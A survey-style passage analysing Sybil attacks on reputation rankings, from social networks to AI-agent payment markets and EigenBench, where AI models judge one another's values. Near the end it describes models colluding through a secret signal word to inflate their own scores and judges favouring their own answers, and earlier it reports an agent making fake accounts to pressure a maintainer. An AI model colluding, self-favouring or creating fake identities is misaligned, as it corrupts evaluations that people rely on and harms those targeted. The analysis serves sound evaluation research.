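SybilRank and similar methods assume that real users form one well-connected region and that few of them befriend fakes, but researchers have challenged both assumptions. *SoK*, a survey of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, concludes that real users form many close communities with few links between them. A real user in another community can look just like a fake. SybilRank deals with this by placing seeds in every community, which works only if the operator can find the communities and verify someone in each.

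Alvisi and colleagues suggest giving each user a list of trustworthy accounts within the user's own community, a more modest goal than classifying everyone. They adopt a method by Andersen, Chung and Lang, which runs PageRank with all restarts at that user and ranks accounts by their score divided by their number of friends. They prove that for almost any starting user in a well-connected community, the top of the list consists almost entirely of community members. However, the list provides little information about honest people elsewhere.

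The second assumption failed on RenRen, a Chinese social network. Fakes there mostly didn't link to one another, and each had many real users as friends. Alvisi and colleagues simulated this pattern on Facebook data and tested five methods, including the one they had adopted. They didn't test SybilRank. The five methods ranked a random real user above a random fake 34% to 49% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

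Tuenti may have been an easier case because people could join only by invitation, so every fake was linked at least to whoever had invited it. Many of the fakes that SybilRank found there also formed clusters. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that fakes with many real friends can rank high, so SybilRank may have missed some of these.

Alvisi and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of defence. On RenRen, other researchers used two simple signs to identify more than 98% of fakes, with fewer than 0.5% false alarms. Other users accepted less than half of a typical fake's friend requests, and its friends rarely knew one another. Fakes can avoid both signs by befriending other fakes. For example, if real users accept one of a fake's requests and refuse nine, the fake needs eight friends among other fakes to raise its acceptance rate to 50%. But these links push fakes back towards the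 clusters that methods like SybilRank can detect.

*Thank You For Being A Friend*, by Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues, tested three later systems that combine links with behaviour in this way. VoteTrust counts refused friend requests. Integro predicts which real users are likely to accept fakes and reduces the weight of their friendships. SybilFrame estimates how likely each account and each friendship is to be fake. Based on an earlier study, the simulated attacks had real users accept 20% of requests from a stranger with no friends in common, rising to 70% with enough mutual friends. The attackers sent requests at random until someone accepted, then approached that person's friends.

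None of the three systems reliably detected these attackers. VoteTrust did best, but to catch every fake it would also have flagged about 30% of real users, or about 10% if people were more cautious about accepting requests. Koll and colleagues didn't have the data that Integro and SybilFrame need to make their predictions, so they simulated those predictions using published error rates. The attack requires little skill. It works because real users choose to accept the attackers' requests, and no calculation on the resulting links alone can detect that those users were deceived.

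### Charging for identities

Another approach is to make each identity cost something, so that an honest user pays once and an attacker with 100 Sybils pays 100 times. Such costs have often been very low. Koll and colleagues cite prices of $0.02 to $0.10 for a ready-made fake account, from 2013 research. At those prices, the 100 Sybils that took an attacker from the bottom to first place in the PageRank example would cost $2 to $10.

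Puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers have a similar weakness. Alvisi and colleagues put the cost of getting past one at a fraction of a cent, even before AI models could read distorted text and recognise objects in photographs. The puzzle that Kamvar and colleagues proposed for EigenTrust, reading text in an image, no longer shows that a user is human. Harder puzzles or higher fees would deter more attackers but also keep out honest people with little time or money. Alvisi and colleagues note that blocking internet addresses also affects honest users, because it penalises everyone who shares a connection.

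Proof of personhood tries to give each person exactly one identity, for example by checking documents or fingerprints. This avoids the problem with puzzles, but somebody has to do the checking, so the system is no longer trustless in the trilemma's terms. Nasrulin and colleagues warn that such checks also reduce privacy. A verified person can still sell an identity or let an AI model use it. One identity per person may also be the wrong limit where the legitimate participants are programs, since one owner can have good reasons to run many.

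## Do these scores work for AI agents that trade with each other?

AI agents have started to buy data, computing time and other services from one another, often without a person approving each purchase. Many of them pay through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website for a single request, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. A typical payment is about one cent, too little to cover a card fee or a human review. The buyer must choose among sellers it has never dealt with, and anything a seller says about itself may be false.

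Researchers chose the players in the experiments with language models in reputation games, but anyone can add players to an open market. An identity there is usually a wallet, an account on a public blockchain that a program can create at almost no cost. AI agents can also create fake identities themselves. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

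### What enters the trust matrix

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC, based on calls, the requests that one agent sends to another. It applies PageRank's equation twice, once for usage (x) and once for competence (y):

x = (1 − a)xU + ap

y = (1 − a)yQ + ap.

The matrix U records how often each agent has called each other agent, with recent calls counting for more. Each entry of the matrix Q is the number of calls multiplied by log(1 + eᵘ), where u rises with success and quality and falls with delay, cost and risk. Both are normalised. Agent j's final score is proportional to xⱼᵐyⱼ¹⁻ᵐ, where xⱼ is its usage score, yⱼ is its competence score, and m sets how much usage matters. With m = ½, an agent with 0.09 for usage and 0.01 for competence ties with an agent that has 0.03 for both, so high usage can't fully make up for low competence.

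EigenTrust subtracts bad downloads from good ones, whereas AgentRank-UC adds a little to the competence matrix even for a bad call, because log(1 + eᵘ) is always positive. Seven calls with u = −1 add slightly more than one call with u = 2, so competence partly measures the number of calls. Like EigenTrust, AgentRank-UC assumes that good workers rate truthfully, since it gives more weight to reports from competent agents. Because calls are private, callers have to publish signed summaries of them, which a marketplace operator would check by auditing perhaps 1–5%.

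Blockchain payments are already public. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, use them in a method called TraceRank, which treats each payment as an endorsement by the payer. A service's score is

rᵢ = sᵢ + (1 − a)(w₁ᵢr₁ + … + wₙᵢrₙ),

where sᵢ is a reputation score from outside the payment network, based for example on trading performance or social media, and wⱼᵢ is payer j's share of the payments that i receives. A payment of v dollars counts as log(1 + v), and fades with age.

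PageRank divides up the trust that each agent gives, while TraceRank divides up the payments that each service receives, so a service's TraceRank score depends on the average standing of its customers. Suppose 50 traders with outside scores of 1 pay $100 each to one service, while 10,000 new wallets with scores of zero pay $1 each to a second service. If neither service has an outside score and a = 0.15, the first scores 0.85 and the second scores zero, as Shi and Joo intend.

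Because of the averaging, a service with one customer also scores 0.85 if that customer is one of the traders, even if the trader paid only a cent and was unhappy with the service. An attacker could also halve the first service's score by paying it $1 from each of 333 new wallets, whose scores of zero would pull down the average. The logarithm is meant to limit the influence of big spenders, but someone who splits a $100 payment into a hundred $1 payments gets 15 times the weight. Shi and Joo report no test of TraceRank.

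In TrustFlow, a method by Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, an agent's reputation is a list of numbers that represents what it is good at. The equation is

Rⱼ = (1 − a)(w₁ⱼf(R₁, d₁ⱼ) + … + wₙⱼf(Rₙ, dₙⱼ)) + aTⱼ + Kⱼ.

Here w is a normalised trust matrix in which paid interactions start with three times the usual weight, dᵢⱼ represents the topic of i's dealings with j, Tⱼ comes from j's own published content, and Kⱼ is outside evidence. The function f keeps only the part of i's reputation that fits the topic. One version is f(R, d) = max(0, R·d)d. If an agent with a reputation of 0.8 in medicine and 0.1 in law hires another agent for legal work, it can pass on only the 0.1.

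Topic-sensitive PageRank changes where restarts go but uses the same links for every topic, whereas TrustFlow changes what each link carries. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multi-topic version of EigenTrust for a similar reason: with a single score, an agent can earn trust in one field and abuse it in another. But agents mostly pay others for work they can't do themselves, so a typical customer may have little reputation to pass on in the topic it is paying for.

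### Simulated colluders

Krishanamachari and Rajesh simulated a market that included a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that called one another often. After 36 rounds, they measured the clique's share of the total score and the true competence of the ten highest-ranked agents outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges cover three types of task:

| Ranking | Clique's share of the score | Competence of the top ten others |
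|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Plain success rate | 6–7% | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC, which combines usage and competence, resisted the clique better than usage alone, mainly because of the competence score. Competence alone did better still, and the plain success rate did best. Krishanamachari and Rajesh treat the success rate as an ideal that real markets can't reach, because in the simulation reports were plentiful and every caller got the same quality of work. But none of the colluders lied about results, which would be the obvious way to attack a competence score.

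They also prove that a clique can't capture the whole score by calling itself, provided this leaves the competence scores unchanged. The guarantee is weak. With 100 agents, equal restarts, a = 0.15 and m = ½, it limits a clique of five with 5% of the competence score to 85% of the final score. Its condition is also hard to meet, because the clique's calls to itself change the competence matrix, which counts calls. As in PageRank, the clique could also gain by adding Sybils if each one received restarts. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents more of the restarts and letting new identities gain influence only gradually.

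Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 simulated agents in eight fields, such as medicine and finance. Ten search queries each returned five agents, and 78% of the results came from the right field. Under four kinds of attack, that share ranged from 74% to 80%.

This is weak evidence of resistance, because the test measured whether agents worked in the right field, not whether they were honest. A malicious medical agent that reached the top of a medical search would have counted as a correct result. The attackers also mostly linked to one another, to accomplices or to popular agents, and they never persuaded an honest agent to hire them. The spies that got past EigenTrust did so by first earning honest agents' trust.

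### Putting a price on manipulation

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Circle, the company that issues USDC, report a test that used 157 days of real x402 payment records, covering 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. Their method, also called Anduin, calculates maximum flow separately for each buyer, so it isn't an eigenvector method.

To rate a seller who is new to you, Anduin finds other buyers who have paid both that seller and a seller you already use. Trust flows from you to the sellers you know, then to those other buyers, and finally to the new seller. No link can carry more than the amount paid along it. Suppose you have paid a known seller $4, one other buyer has paid $8 to each seller, and a second has paid $1 to each. The maximum flow is 4, because everything has to pass through your $4 link. Many sellers would tie under this rule, so Anduin's preferred version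 multiplies your link's limit by the number of other buyers, which is two here, and the new seller scores 8.

Collaborative filtering, the "customers who bought this also bought" method, counts the buyers that two sellers share, so an attacker can raise its score by creating wallets that each make a tiny payment to a known seller and another to the attacker's own service. Under Anduin, those wallets carry only as much trust as they pay to the known seller, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. An attacker who pays known sellers m dollars can't score above m, however many wallets it uses.

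Ramji and colleagues tested this on 813 buyers who later paid a seller that was new to them, and who had spent $41,331 between them in the previous 90 days. They checked how often each ranking put the buyer's actual next choice first. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to reach a given rank for all 813 buyers at once:

| Ranking | Next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
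|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Anduin, plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Anduin, preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

The preferred version predicted choices about as well as collaborative filtering. Reaching first place in its ranking cost an attacker 23 times as much as under collaborative filtering, or 20% of the buyers' total spending. Reaching the top five cost 4%, and the top 25 cost 1.3%. Attackers can also target individual buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place in that buyer's ranking cost $291. That attack could still pay off if it diverted a few per cent of the buyer's spending.

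Ramji and colleagues searched for the cheapest attack instead of scripting one, so their result is stronger than the simulations of AgentRank-UC and TrustFlow. If such a test finds a cheap attack, that is enough to reject the design. Otherwise, it shows only that manipulation is expensive for an attacker who obeys the model's rules.

One of those rules is that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. Suppose the attacker does own one, and the buyer has paid it $1. The attacker creates 100 wallets, and each pays $1 to that seller and $1 to the attacker's new service. The new service then scores 100 under Anduin's preferred version, whereas plain maximum flow would limit it to 1. All the money returns to the attacker, who loses only the fees on 200 payments, about $3.40 at the average fee that Ramji and colleagues use. Any established seller could do this to promote a second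 service.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker, on the grounds that such a payment would mean the attacker had provided a real service. A seller that takes an honest buyer's money and delivers nothing breaks that assumption.

### Is a payment an endorsement?

A payment shows that a buyer chose a seller, but not that the buyer was satisfied. Returning to the seller is better evidence of that, but about half of the buyer–seller pairs in Ramji and colleagues' data had only one payment. Anduin's predictions were most accurate when it counted the days on which a buyer had paid a seller. It then ranked the buyer's next choice first 25.5% of the time. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their main cost tests because they couldn't put a price on an attacker's waiting time.

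Buyer and seller may also be the same person, which makes the payment wash trading. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 137 million x402 payments made on Base, one of the main blockchains for such payments, up to June 2026. They sorted them by what the records could prove:

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet paying itself, or money circling in a closed set of wallets | 21% | 54% |
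| Between wallets linked by funding or matching addresses | 64% | 17% |
| No link found | 15% | 29% |

In one case, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single service, which sent 98% of its income back to the funder. Such payments are nearly free because the companies that process x402 payments usually cover the blockchain fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 137 million payments totaled only about $356,000.

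Some of the linked payments may not have been deceptive, since a company that hosts many customers' agents might fund them all from one account. Independent trade could therefore have been worth as much as $20.3 million of the $44.1 million total. But only $187,861 demonstrably went to services in x402's main public catalogue from buyers with no detected link.

Wash trading directly defeats rankings by number or value of payments. It affects TraceRank less, because wallets without an outside reputation have none to pass on, and Anduin less, because the wash traders' wallets have to pay sellers the buyer already uses. But it weakens the evidence for Anduin, because Ramji and colleagues removed only payments from a wallet to itself. Some of the "next choices" that Anduin predicted may have been one operator's wallets paying another of its services. Even a genuine next choice doesn't show whether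 the seller was any good.

Payments also give more influence to agents with more money. Of the 813 buyers, the 79 biggest spenders accounted for 91% of the spending. A large payment may only mean that a service is expensive, and weighting links by dollars gave slightly worse predictions than counting payments. TraceRank's logarithm reduces the influence of large payments, but its outside scores can still favor wealthy agents if successful trading raises those scores.

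Most sellers have very little history for any method to use. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 84,314 sellers but only 16,892 buyers in 30 days of x402 payments on Base, with total sales averaging less than $8 per seller. Anduin can't advise a buyer that has never bought anything, and it can't rate a seller until another buyer that shares a supplier with the one asking has paid that seller. The test also left out sellers that had only one customer. AgentRank-UC uses restarts to give every newcomer some score, but Sybils get the same benefit.

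### Public registries of agents

Agents can also leave explicit ratings. ERC-8004, a standard introduced on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets anyone register an AI agent. Any wallet can rate the agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains as of August 3.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of whichever ratings the user selects. Its designers expected others to build systems that score the reviewers, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that no such layer existed yet. They studied registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

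| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard doesn't fix a rating scale, so a single extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if the scale stopped at 100, one extra rating of 100 would raise the typical agent's average above 90.

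Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. This method may overstate the abuse, because honest agents that use the same hosting company can also share a funder. Other evidence suggests that few of the ratings came from real customers. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no proof of a payment or a task, and 94% of reviewers on Base had made no payment of the kind x402 normally uses.

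Running EigenTrust on these ratings with well-chosen seeds would remove most of the fake reviewers' influence, since no chain of trust would reach them. It would also leave most rated agents on Base with no score, because only fake reviewers have rated them.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task. Requiring a payment would make attacking a rival more expensive, because the reviewer would have to buy something from the rival first, though often for only a cent. It would do little to stop sellers from praising themselves through fake customers, since the sellers would be paying themselves. They also suggest limiting the total influence of wallets that share a funder, which would make self-praise harder but also limit honest agents that share a hosting company.

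## Can AI models rank each other's values?

Checking whether an AI model is kind is harder than checking whether a seller in an agent market delivered a service, because reasonable people disagree about which of two answers is kinder. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) proposes having AI models judge one another's answers and combining the judgments with EigenTrust. The paper, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, names Aaronson's post on eigenmorality as its inspiration. But its scores work like PageRank's, since a model's score depends on how other models judge its answers, not on how it treats them.

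### From verdicts to scores

EigenBench needs a group of models, a collection of scenarios, and a "constitution", a written list of criteria for the value in question. The constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, one of which favours answers that seem to come from "actual caring rather than performative concern". Most of the scenarios are questions from Reddit, such as how humans will become extinct.

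Two models answer the same question without seeing the constitution. A judge, also a model, sees the constitution and both answers but not the names of the models that wrote them. It comments on each answer separately, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from Chang and colleagues' conference talk, DeepSeek v3 joked about human extinction and Grok 4 said extinction wasn't inevitable. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, preferred Grok's answer because it showed more compassion.

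The judge also compares the answers in the opposite order, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Such conflicts are common. In a test of five small models, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 40% of cases, and in 26% when it commented on each answer before choosing. The published procedure picks the judge at random from the whole group, so with eight models the judge is one of the two competitors a quarter of the time.

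A statistical model then estimates how strong each competitor is in each judge's eyes. Write sᵢⱼ for model j's strength according to judge i. When judge i compares j with k, the chances that it prefers j, prefers k, or declares a tie are in the proportions

sᵢⱼ : sᵢₖ : λᵢ√(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ),

where λᵢ measures how readily judge i declares ties. The strengths come from two lists of numbers. One describes what the judge pays attention to (its "lens"), and the other describes how the competitor tends to behave (its "disposition"). In a run in which Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures, the lenses lined up roughly from secular to religious, with Richard Feynman and Lenin at one end and Pope Francis at the other. The figures judged Martin Luther King the kindest.

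The entry Tᵢⱼ of the trust matrix is the estimated chance that judge i would choose j's answer as the best of all N, with ties broken at random. It is proportional to

sᵢⱼ + ½λᵢ(√(sᵢⱼsᵢ₁) + … + √(sᵢⱼsᵢₙ)),

where the sum leaves out j itself. Suppose a judge with λ = 1 sees three models with strengths 4, 1 and 1. Comparing the strongest with either of the others, it prefers the strongest 57% of the time, the other 14%, and declares a tie 29%. The formula gives 6, 2.5 and 2.5, so the judge's row in the trust matrix is 0.55, 0.23 and 0.23. If the judge never declared ties, the row would be 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so frequent ties make a judge's trust more even.

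The scores are the leading eigenvector, t = tT, which is unique without restarts because every entry of T is positive. Chang and colleagues describe the scores in terms of a rotating judge, where the next judge is the model whose answer the current judge chose as best. A model's score is the share of time it spends as judge. They then convert the scores to the scale used for chess ratings with the formula 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Ntⱼ). An equal share of the trust gives a rating of 1500, and twice that share gives 1620.

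Weighting the judges this way makes sense only if models that act on a value also recognise it better in others. EigenTrust relies on a similar assumption, that peers who supply good files rate truthfully. In their talk, Chang and colleagues say their key insight is that kinder models are better judges of kindness. They are more cautious in a footnote to the paper, where they say this is probably true of kindness but plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness. Flattery is a clearer exception, because a model that flatters everyone may judge it poorly, while a blunt model could probably recognise it easily.

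### Kindness, conservatism and deep ecology

Chang and colleagues ranked eight models from 2025 on three constitutions, using about 30,000 comparisons for each. The conservatism constitution is based on ten principles by the American writer Russell Kirk. The one for deep ecology, a philosophy that values non-human life for its own sake, is based on eight principles by the movement's founders. The last column shows how the models rated their own kindness on a scale from 1 to 7:

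| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology | Own kindness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 | 7.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 | 6.88 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 | 6.50 |

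The models' ranking changes a lot from one value to another, so the scores don't just measure which models write the best answers. The scores also differ from the models' ratings of themselves. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating for kindness and came third, while Grok 4 gave itself a perfect rating and came sixth.

A second experiment gave five models five different personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate), for 25 combinations. Chang and colleagues attribute 79% of the variance in the kindness scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and conclude from this that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. However, the 79% is all the variance within each model, so it includes noise and any tendency for a persona to suit one model better than another. If each combination had a random score, about 17% of the variance would still fall between models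 on average. Consistent differences between personas would lower that figure, but the published split doesn't isolate them. The 21% is therefore only modest evidence of lasting dispositions.

EigenBench can also check whether training has given a model the character its developers wanted. Chang and colleagues compared six small open models, including three versions of Llama 3.1 8b. The original scored 1426, the lowest of the six. A version that other researchers had trained on a "loving" constitution scored 1573, and a version that had the constitution only in its prompt scored 1579. None of the other three models scored above 1468. Such a large difference is probably real, but the two loving versions also judged the models, and their scores gave their verdicts 52% of the total weight. Using only the other four judges' verdicts would have been a better test.

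### How stable are the scores?

Chang and colleagues varied the scenarios, the wording of the constitution and the group of models. Changing the scenarios had the largest effect. These are the kindness scores of five models on the Reddit questions, on moral dilemmas for AI systems, and on questions that volunteers had put to a chatbot:

| Scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT 4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek v3 |
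|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1567 | 1530 | 1478 | 1468 | 1419 |
| AI dilemmas | 1543 | 1538 | 1433 | 1493 | 1468 |
| Chatbot questions | 1568 | 1460 | 1403 | 1559 | 1448 |

Only Gemini keeps the same rank throughout, although Chang and colleagues call these scores relatively consistent. Grok gains 91 points between the first row and the last, and GPT 4.1 falls from third place to fifth. A kindness score therefore needs a description of the questions used to produce it.

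The constitution's wording mattered less. Five models each wrote a conservatism constitution from Kirk's principles, and the standard deviation of each model's score across the five versions was at most 16 points. Writing the constitution did not seem to raise a model's own score. But 16 points is enough to reorder models with close scores, and six of the eight models in the conservatism ranking are within 24 points of one another.

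Adding two Claude models to a group of four changed most of the original scores by 11 points or less, but Grok 4 lost 23 points and fell behind GPT 4.1.

More data reduces random error, but slowly. In a run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, the difference between scores from two separate samples shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. Each comparison can require five model calls: two for the answers, two for the comments and one for the verdict. Chang and colleagues later proposed a version that takes less computation, in which judges rate answers directly instead of in pairs. They also set up ValueArena, a website that shows EigenBench rankings and lets users compare models' answers.

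EigenBench measures how models behave on average. A model that is kind in 999 conversations and dangerous in the next could still come first.

### Do people agree with the judges?

Seven people, including some of the researchers, judged the same eight models for kindness, on about 50 scenarios each. Chang and colleagues calculated how each person and each model would divide its trust among the eight, then added up the differences between pairs of judges to measure how far apart they were. People differed from one another by 0.3133 on average and from the models by 0.3130. Chang and colleagues conclude that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate one another's.

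The first average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros, that average rises to 0.366, so the models were closer to people than people were to one another.

That sounds better for the models than it is. Each person gave only about 400 verdicts, while each model gave thousands, so chance moved the human estimates further apart. A judge that trusted all eight models equally could also be fairly close to everyone, because people's differences from it would be in different directions. Chang and colleagues don't report how close such a judge would have been. For comparison, the distance between the kindness scores in the table above and eight equal scores is only 0.19. The people also declared ties much more often than the models and disagreed about what mattered, so seven of them can't establish what people in general consider kind. (Chang and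 colleagues also try mixing human and model judges in a single calculation.)

### Science questions with known answers

Chang and colleagues also tested EigenBench on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the ranking by accuracy, a Kendall's τ of about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A random ranking would do this well about once in 200,000 tries.

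But EigenBench succeeded mostly at separating weak models from strong ones. It put the four least accurate models in the right order, but among the nine most accurate it misordered 11 of the 36 pairs (τ = 0.39). It misordered only one other pair. Kimi K2 was third in accuracy, but EigenBench ranked it eighth.

GPQA is also an easy case for EigenBench's premise. A model that knows the answer to a chemistry question can both give it and recognise it, so answering well and judging well are almost the same skill. Answering kindly and judging kindness well may be much less closely related.

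### Do the weights help?

The simplest alternative to eigenvector weights is to weight all judges equally and average their rows of the trust matrix. This takes no extra data, because EigenBench's calculation produces that average after its first round. Chang and colleagues explain why they expect eigenvector weights to be better, but they don't report a comparison of the two.

On GPQA the two methods must have given nearly the same result. The scores ranged from 0.048 to 0.076, around an equal share of 0.067, so replacing equal weights with eigenvector weights moved 4.5% of the total weight from below-average models to above-average ones. If the judges that gained weight gave a model 8% of their trust on average, and those that lost weight gave it 6%, its score would change by 0.045 × 0.02, or 0.0009. That could reorder a few near-ties but not much else. In the kindness ranking, the same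 change moved about 10% of the total weight.

Tests of similar methods suggest that unequal weights help when some judges are much worse than others. In *PiCO*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 15 models from 2023 judge one another's answers and compared the results with human rankings. With equal weights, 24 of 105 pairs were in the wrong order on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Weights based on the models' true ranking reduced this only to 23. Choosing weights that matched the resulting scores as closely as possible, which is similar to what an eigenvector method does, reduced it to 18. The full method, which also removes the weakest judges, reduced it to 12. *UPME* (2025), which applies the same idea to models that handle images, also reports better rankings when stronger models have more weight.

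Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the weights differently. They assume that judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' quality and γₖ measures how well the judge discriminates between them. A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence. On Chatbot Arena data, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955 with these weights and 0.9699 with equal weights. In one deliberately mixed pool of judges, γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. EigenBench's weights are far more equal, since the kindest model's verdicts count only about twice as much as the least kind model's.

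This method doesn't need EigenBench's premise, because it weights each judge by its verdicts rather than its own answers. But as Xu and colleagues note, γ measures agreement with the group's ranking, not correctness. If most judges share a mistake, a judge that avoids it will appear to discriminate poorly.

*AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) goes further than EigenBench by having the models write the questions too. Each model's weight as a judge is its running average score, so the weights also approach a fixed point. The resulting ranking of 12 open models correlated with their GPQA ranking at τ = 0.52, compared with 0.45 when a single model did all the judging. Loi and colleagues didn't test equal weights either, and they warn that the models could become an "echo chamber" and reinforce one another's weaknesses.

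In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents likewise wrote tasks, answered them and judged one another. Their scores closely followed accuracy on a set of maths problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. All of these tests measure ability or general quality, so they don't show whether the models that best live up to a value are also the best judges of it.

### A secret word

Models can recognise one another even when their names are hidden. A developer could train a model to put a signal in its answers and to favour any answer that contains that signal. Biologists call this a greenbeard effect, after a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help others with green beards.

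Chang and colleagues tested this with GPT 4.1 Mini. They started with three honest personas and added up to five identical copies instructed to use the word "plebeian" and to prefer answers that contained it. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The honest personas' scores hardly changed relative to one another, even when colluders were the majority, but this comparison doesn't measure how much trust they lost as a group. The colluders didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would have let the colluders dominate once they were a majority.

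In fact, disciplined colluders wouldn't need a majority, because EigenBench normally runs without restarts. Suppose two of ten models collude. The eight honest judges give the pair 10% of their trust, half an equal share, and the colluders give only 1% of theirs to honest models. If the pair's combined score is B, the trust flowing in and out must balance:

0.01B = 0.10(1 − B).

B is therefore 0.91, which means two mediocre models get 91% of the total score. A plain average would give them 28%. Uniform restarts with a = 0.15 would reduce their share to 47%, which is still far too much.

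### Models that favour their own

Models may favour their own answers without any secret word. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judged answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Even Qwen did so, though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the names did not help, as judges that could see them favoured their own answers slightly less, by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

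Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found similar favouritism in four families of open models. They show that a common measure of it mostly reflects how good a family's answers are. After they corrected for this, judges still favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of the effect correlated with how likely the judge itself would have been to produce the text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference also persists when judges score answers against specific criteria, and is stronger for answers that a judge recognises as its own.

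The best evidence that style leads models to prefer their own output comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models chose requirements for a story from a shared list, then judged one another's choices. Since the models wrote no prose, their style couldn't identify them, and judges that didn't know who had made a choice showed no preference for their own. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding names, as EigenBench does, should therefore prevent the effect of labels but not the effect of style.

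Self-preference affects EigenBench's scores only if it differs between models. Suppose each judge i moves a share hᵢ of its trust from the whole group to itself. Its score at the fixed point is then multiplied by 1/(1 − hᵢ), up to rescaling. If all the shares are equal, these factors cancel. If one model moves 10% and the others move none, that model gains 18 points on the others, which is more than the 13-point gap between first and second place in the kindness ranking.

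The mix of judges also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise results, compared with a balanced panel. EigenBench's main ranking used eight models from eight developers, but the run with 37 models included six from OpenAI and only one from Microsoft.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Even without favouritism, several judges provide little protection against error if they tend to be wrong about the same things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth

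k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Here r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. However many judges one adds, the total can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, unless the new ones are less similar.

The panel of nine AI judges was right 72% of the time, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

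Kohli also tested weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. Across four sets of questions, this improved on a simple majority vote by at most 0.2 percentage points. EigenBench has to estimate its weights without correct answers, so it seems unlikely to do much better with judges like these.

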